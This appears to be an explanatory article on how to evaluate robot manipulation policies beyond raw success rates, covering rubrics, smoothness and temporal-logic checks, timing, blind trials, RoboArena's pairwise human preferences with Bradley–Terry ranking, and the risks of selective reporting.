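The success test required only that the bar end up on the tray and the tray on the table. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say they did not count collisions with other objects as failures. A buyer with glasses on the table would want to know about those collisions.

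To record such details, they recommend a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers during each run. In another test, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, or 17%. The rubric showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but had lifted the pancake afterwards in only five runs. From the success rate alone, a developer might discard the policy instead of fixing the lifting step.

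### Time, smoothness and interventions

Two successful runs can also differ greatly in quality. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had robots push a bowl of fruit to a marked area and measured how smoothly the arm moved before touching the bowl. In one policy's smoothest run, the arm touched the bowl almost immediately and finished in 4 seconds. In its least smooth run, the arm moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds. Both runs counted as successes, so the policy's average success rate would not show the difference.

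Other aspects of quality can be written as rules that a computer checks against the sensor log. For the bowl, one rule required the robot's hand to be above a set height whenever the robot was touching something, so that it would not press on the table. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. Each run gets a margin, called *robustness*, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it.

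Readers need the margin and the success rate together, because a robot that never touches the bowl can't break the rule. Such a robot had a margin of around 80, compared with around 0 for robots that pushed the bowl. The policy that missed the bowl most often therefore had the most high-margin runs.

Memmel and colleagues found that two policies differed in speed at nudging out a particular book, grasping it and putting it on a table. One policy learned from all 150 demonstrations, 100 of which involved handling other books before the right one. The other learned only from the 35% of demonstration segments that their video judge scored highest. Memmel and colleagues describe the first policy's performance as competitive, but its successful runs took 28.5 ± 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 18.8 ± 1.8 for the second.

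At those speeds, and ignoring failures and pauses, the second policy could move about 190 books an hour and the first about 126. Memmel and colleagues also describe the second policy as varying much less from run to run, though they do not define their ± figures. If the figures are standard deviations, the first policy sometimes takes nearly 40 seconds.

Times from successful runs alone can mislead, though, because a policy that fails whenever the book is hard to reach will have fewer slow runs in its average. Readers need the success rate too, and ideally the times of the failed runs.

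The time limit can also change the success rate. Barreiros and colleagues found that their robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real robot. When the researchers cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate fell to a low level similar to that in simulation.

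A person also has to set up the scene before each run on a real robot. A success rate doesn't include this work, so a robot that leaves objects where it can retry can score the same as one that knocks them to the floor. Self-driving car reports in California count how often the safety driver takes over. A comparable figure for robot arms would be interventions per hour.

### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

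Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tried to measure robot policies carefully enough to detect modest differences. They studied *large behaviour models*, which are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks, and used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Their main question was whether fine-tuning such a model for one task works better than training a policy from scratch on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

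Each group of real trials followed the same procedure:

1. The evaluator arranges the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera view.
2. The robot runs every policy once from that arrangement, in random order. The evaluator resets the scene between runs and does not know which policy is running.
3. For each run, the evaluator fills in a rubric of milestones and failures.

They repeated this for 50 arrangements per task. Since all the policies face the same arrangements on the same robot, changes in lighting or an unusually hard arrangement should affect them about equally.

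The share of milestones completed was especially useful on difficult tasks, such as fitting a bicycle brake rotor or cutting an apple into slices. Across five such tasks that were not part of the model's original training, the fine-tuned model had a statistically significant advantage in success rate on only two, but in milestones completed on four. When both policies almost always fail, their success rates are both close to zero, even if one gets much further through the task than the other.

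Milestones all count the same, however hard or important each one is. Barreiros and colleagues note that in simulation, the milestones depend heavily on the method the task's designer had in mind. A robot that used a different method could miss several of them and still succeed.

Rubrics also require more judgement than a pass-or-fail label. A separate group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. They disagreed with 6.3% of the rubric answers and 2.3% of the success labels, which would be about one disputed label in 50 runs.

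Looking at individual runs also explained a surprising result in simulation. The fine-tuned model turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of 200 runs, much less often than the policy trained from scratch. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of those runs, and it succeeded in about 60% of the other 111. The main problem was that the robot often failed to start moving, which suggests a different fix than if it had handled cups badly.

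Barreiros and colleagues tested particular trained policies, and training the same design again could produce a better or worse one. Even with tests this large, their intervals do not cover that variation, so the results are stronger evidence about those policies than about the methods used to train them.

### Asking people which robot did better

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, took a different approach and let evaluators choose their own tasks. At seven universities with the same type of robot arm, evaluators arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other. They did not know which policies they were comparing. For each pair, they gave:

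- a progress score from 0 to 100 for each policy;
- a preference for one of the policies;
- a written reason for the preference.

The project collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To turn the preferences into a ranking, a standard method gives each policy *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and assumes that

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ_A − θ_B))

In the *Bradley–Terry model*, if policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty and for policies that are better at some tasks than others.

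Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Preferences can therefore capture differences in behavior that nobody listed in advance. However, evaluators decided for themselves what to value, and movement that looks confident to one person may look reckless to another. Their written reasons help readers see why they preferred a policy.

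Atreya and colleagues compared RoboArena's ranking with a reference ranking, which they produced by running all seven policies on every task and averaging 4,284 progress scores. RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. This comparison favours RoboArena, because its preferences and the reference came from the same tasks. The reference is also based only on progress scores, so it can't show whether the preferences measured the quality of movement correctly.

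This ranking also largely leaves out damage. A trained tester first tries each new policy in a few scenes, ready to stop it if it might harm the robot, and only policies that pass enter the comparisons. This precaution is sensible, but it means the ranking omits the policies that failed the safety test.

### Fixed numbers and selected videos

Success rates are still worth reporting. A reader can compare the rates of 20 policies in a minute but can't watch 400 videos of their runs in that time. If researchers fix the test and the number of runs beforehand, the rate also has to include the failures, whereas they can choose which videos to show. A policy that succeeds one time in five has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs, and a video of one success is enough for an impressive demonstration.

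Researchers can also choose which measures to report after seeing the results. If they compare two equally good policies on ten independent measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. Reporting time, smoothness and collisions as well as success is safer if researchers choose all the measures before the test.

Researchers can also select a success rate by choosing how hard the test is. Barreiros and colleagues say they could easily raise or lower their rates by changing the range of starting arrangements. They aimed for rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and treat those differences as more important than the rates. Comparing their percentages with another lab's would therefore be a poor way to tell which lab has the better robot.

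Kress-Gazit and colleagues combine numbers with descriptions in their energy-bar report. They define success, show photographs of the ten starting positions, and note that the tests took place on two days, four days apart. They report the counts with their uncertainty, the smoothness of the successful runs, and the causes of the failures. They also urge researchers to release recordings of their test runs so that others can measure things the original team did not consider.

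Reviewing hundreds of recordings takes time, so Atreya and colleagues tested whether language models could help. A vision-language model sorts the runs by type of task, and its categories matched a human expert's about 95% of the time. Another model then uses these categories and the evaluators' feedback to write a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses. The report must cite particular runs as evidence, and the system adds their videos so that readers can check the claims.

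The model that writes the report doesn't watch the videos, so it relies on the evaluators' comments to describe how a robot behaves. It could also cite an atypical run. Atreya and colleagues therefore compared the report on their strongest policy with the win rates for each type of task, and most of the report's claims matched. Readers of this kind of report can use the win rates to check whether its examples are typical, and watch the videos to see what behavior those rates reflect.

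Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could eventually optimise for human preferences too, without making robots more useful. Letting evaluators choose their own tasks also makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, so they recommend smaller controlled tests alongside RoboArena. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes the same difficulty and adds that RoboArena covers only one type of robot. Its own method also compares policies in pairs, but it can give more trials to pairs whose order is still uncertain, which uses scarce robot time better than testing every pair equally often.
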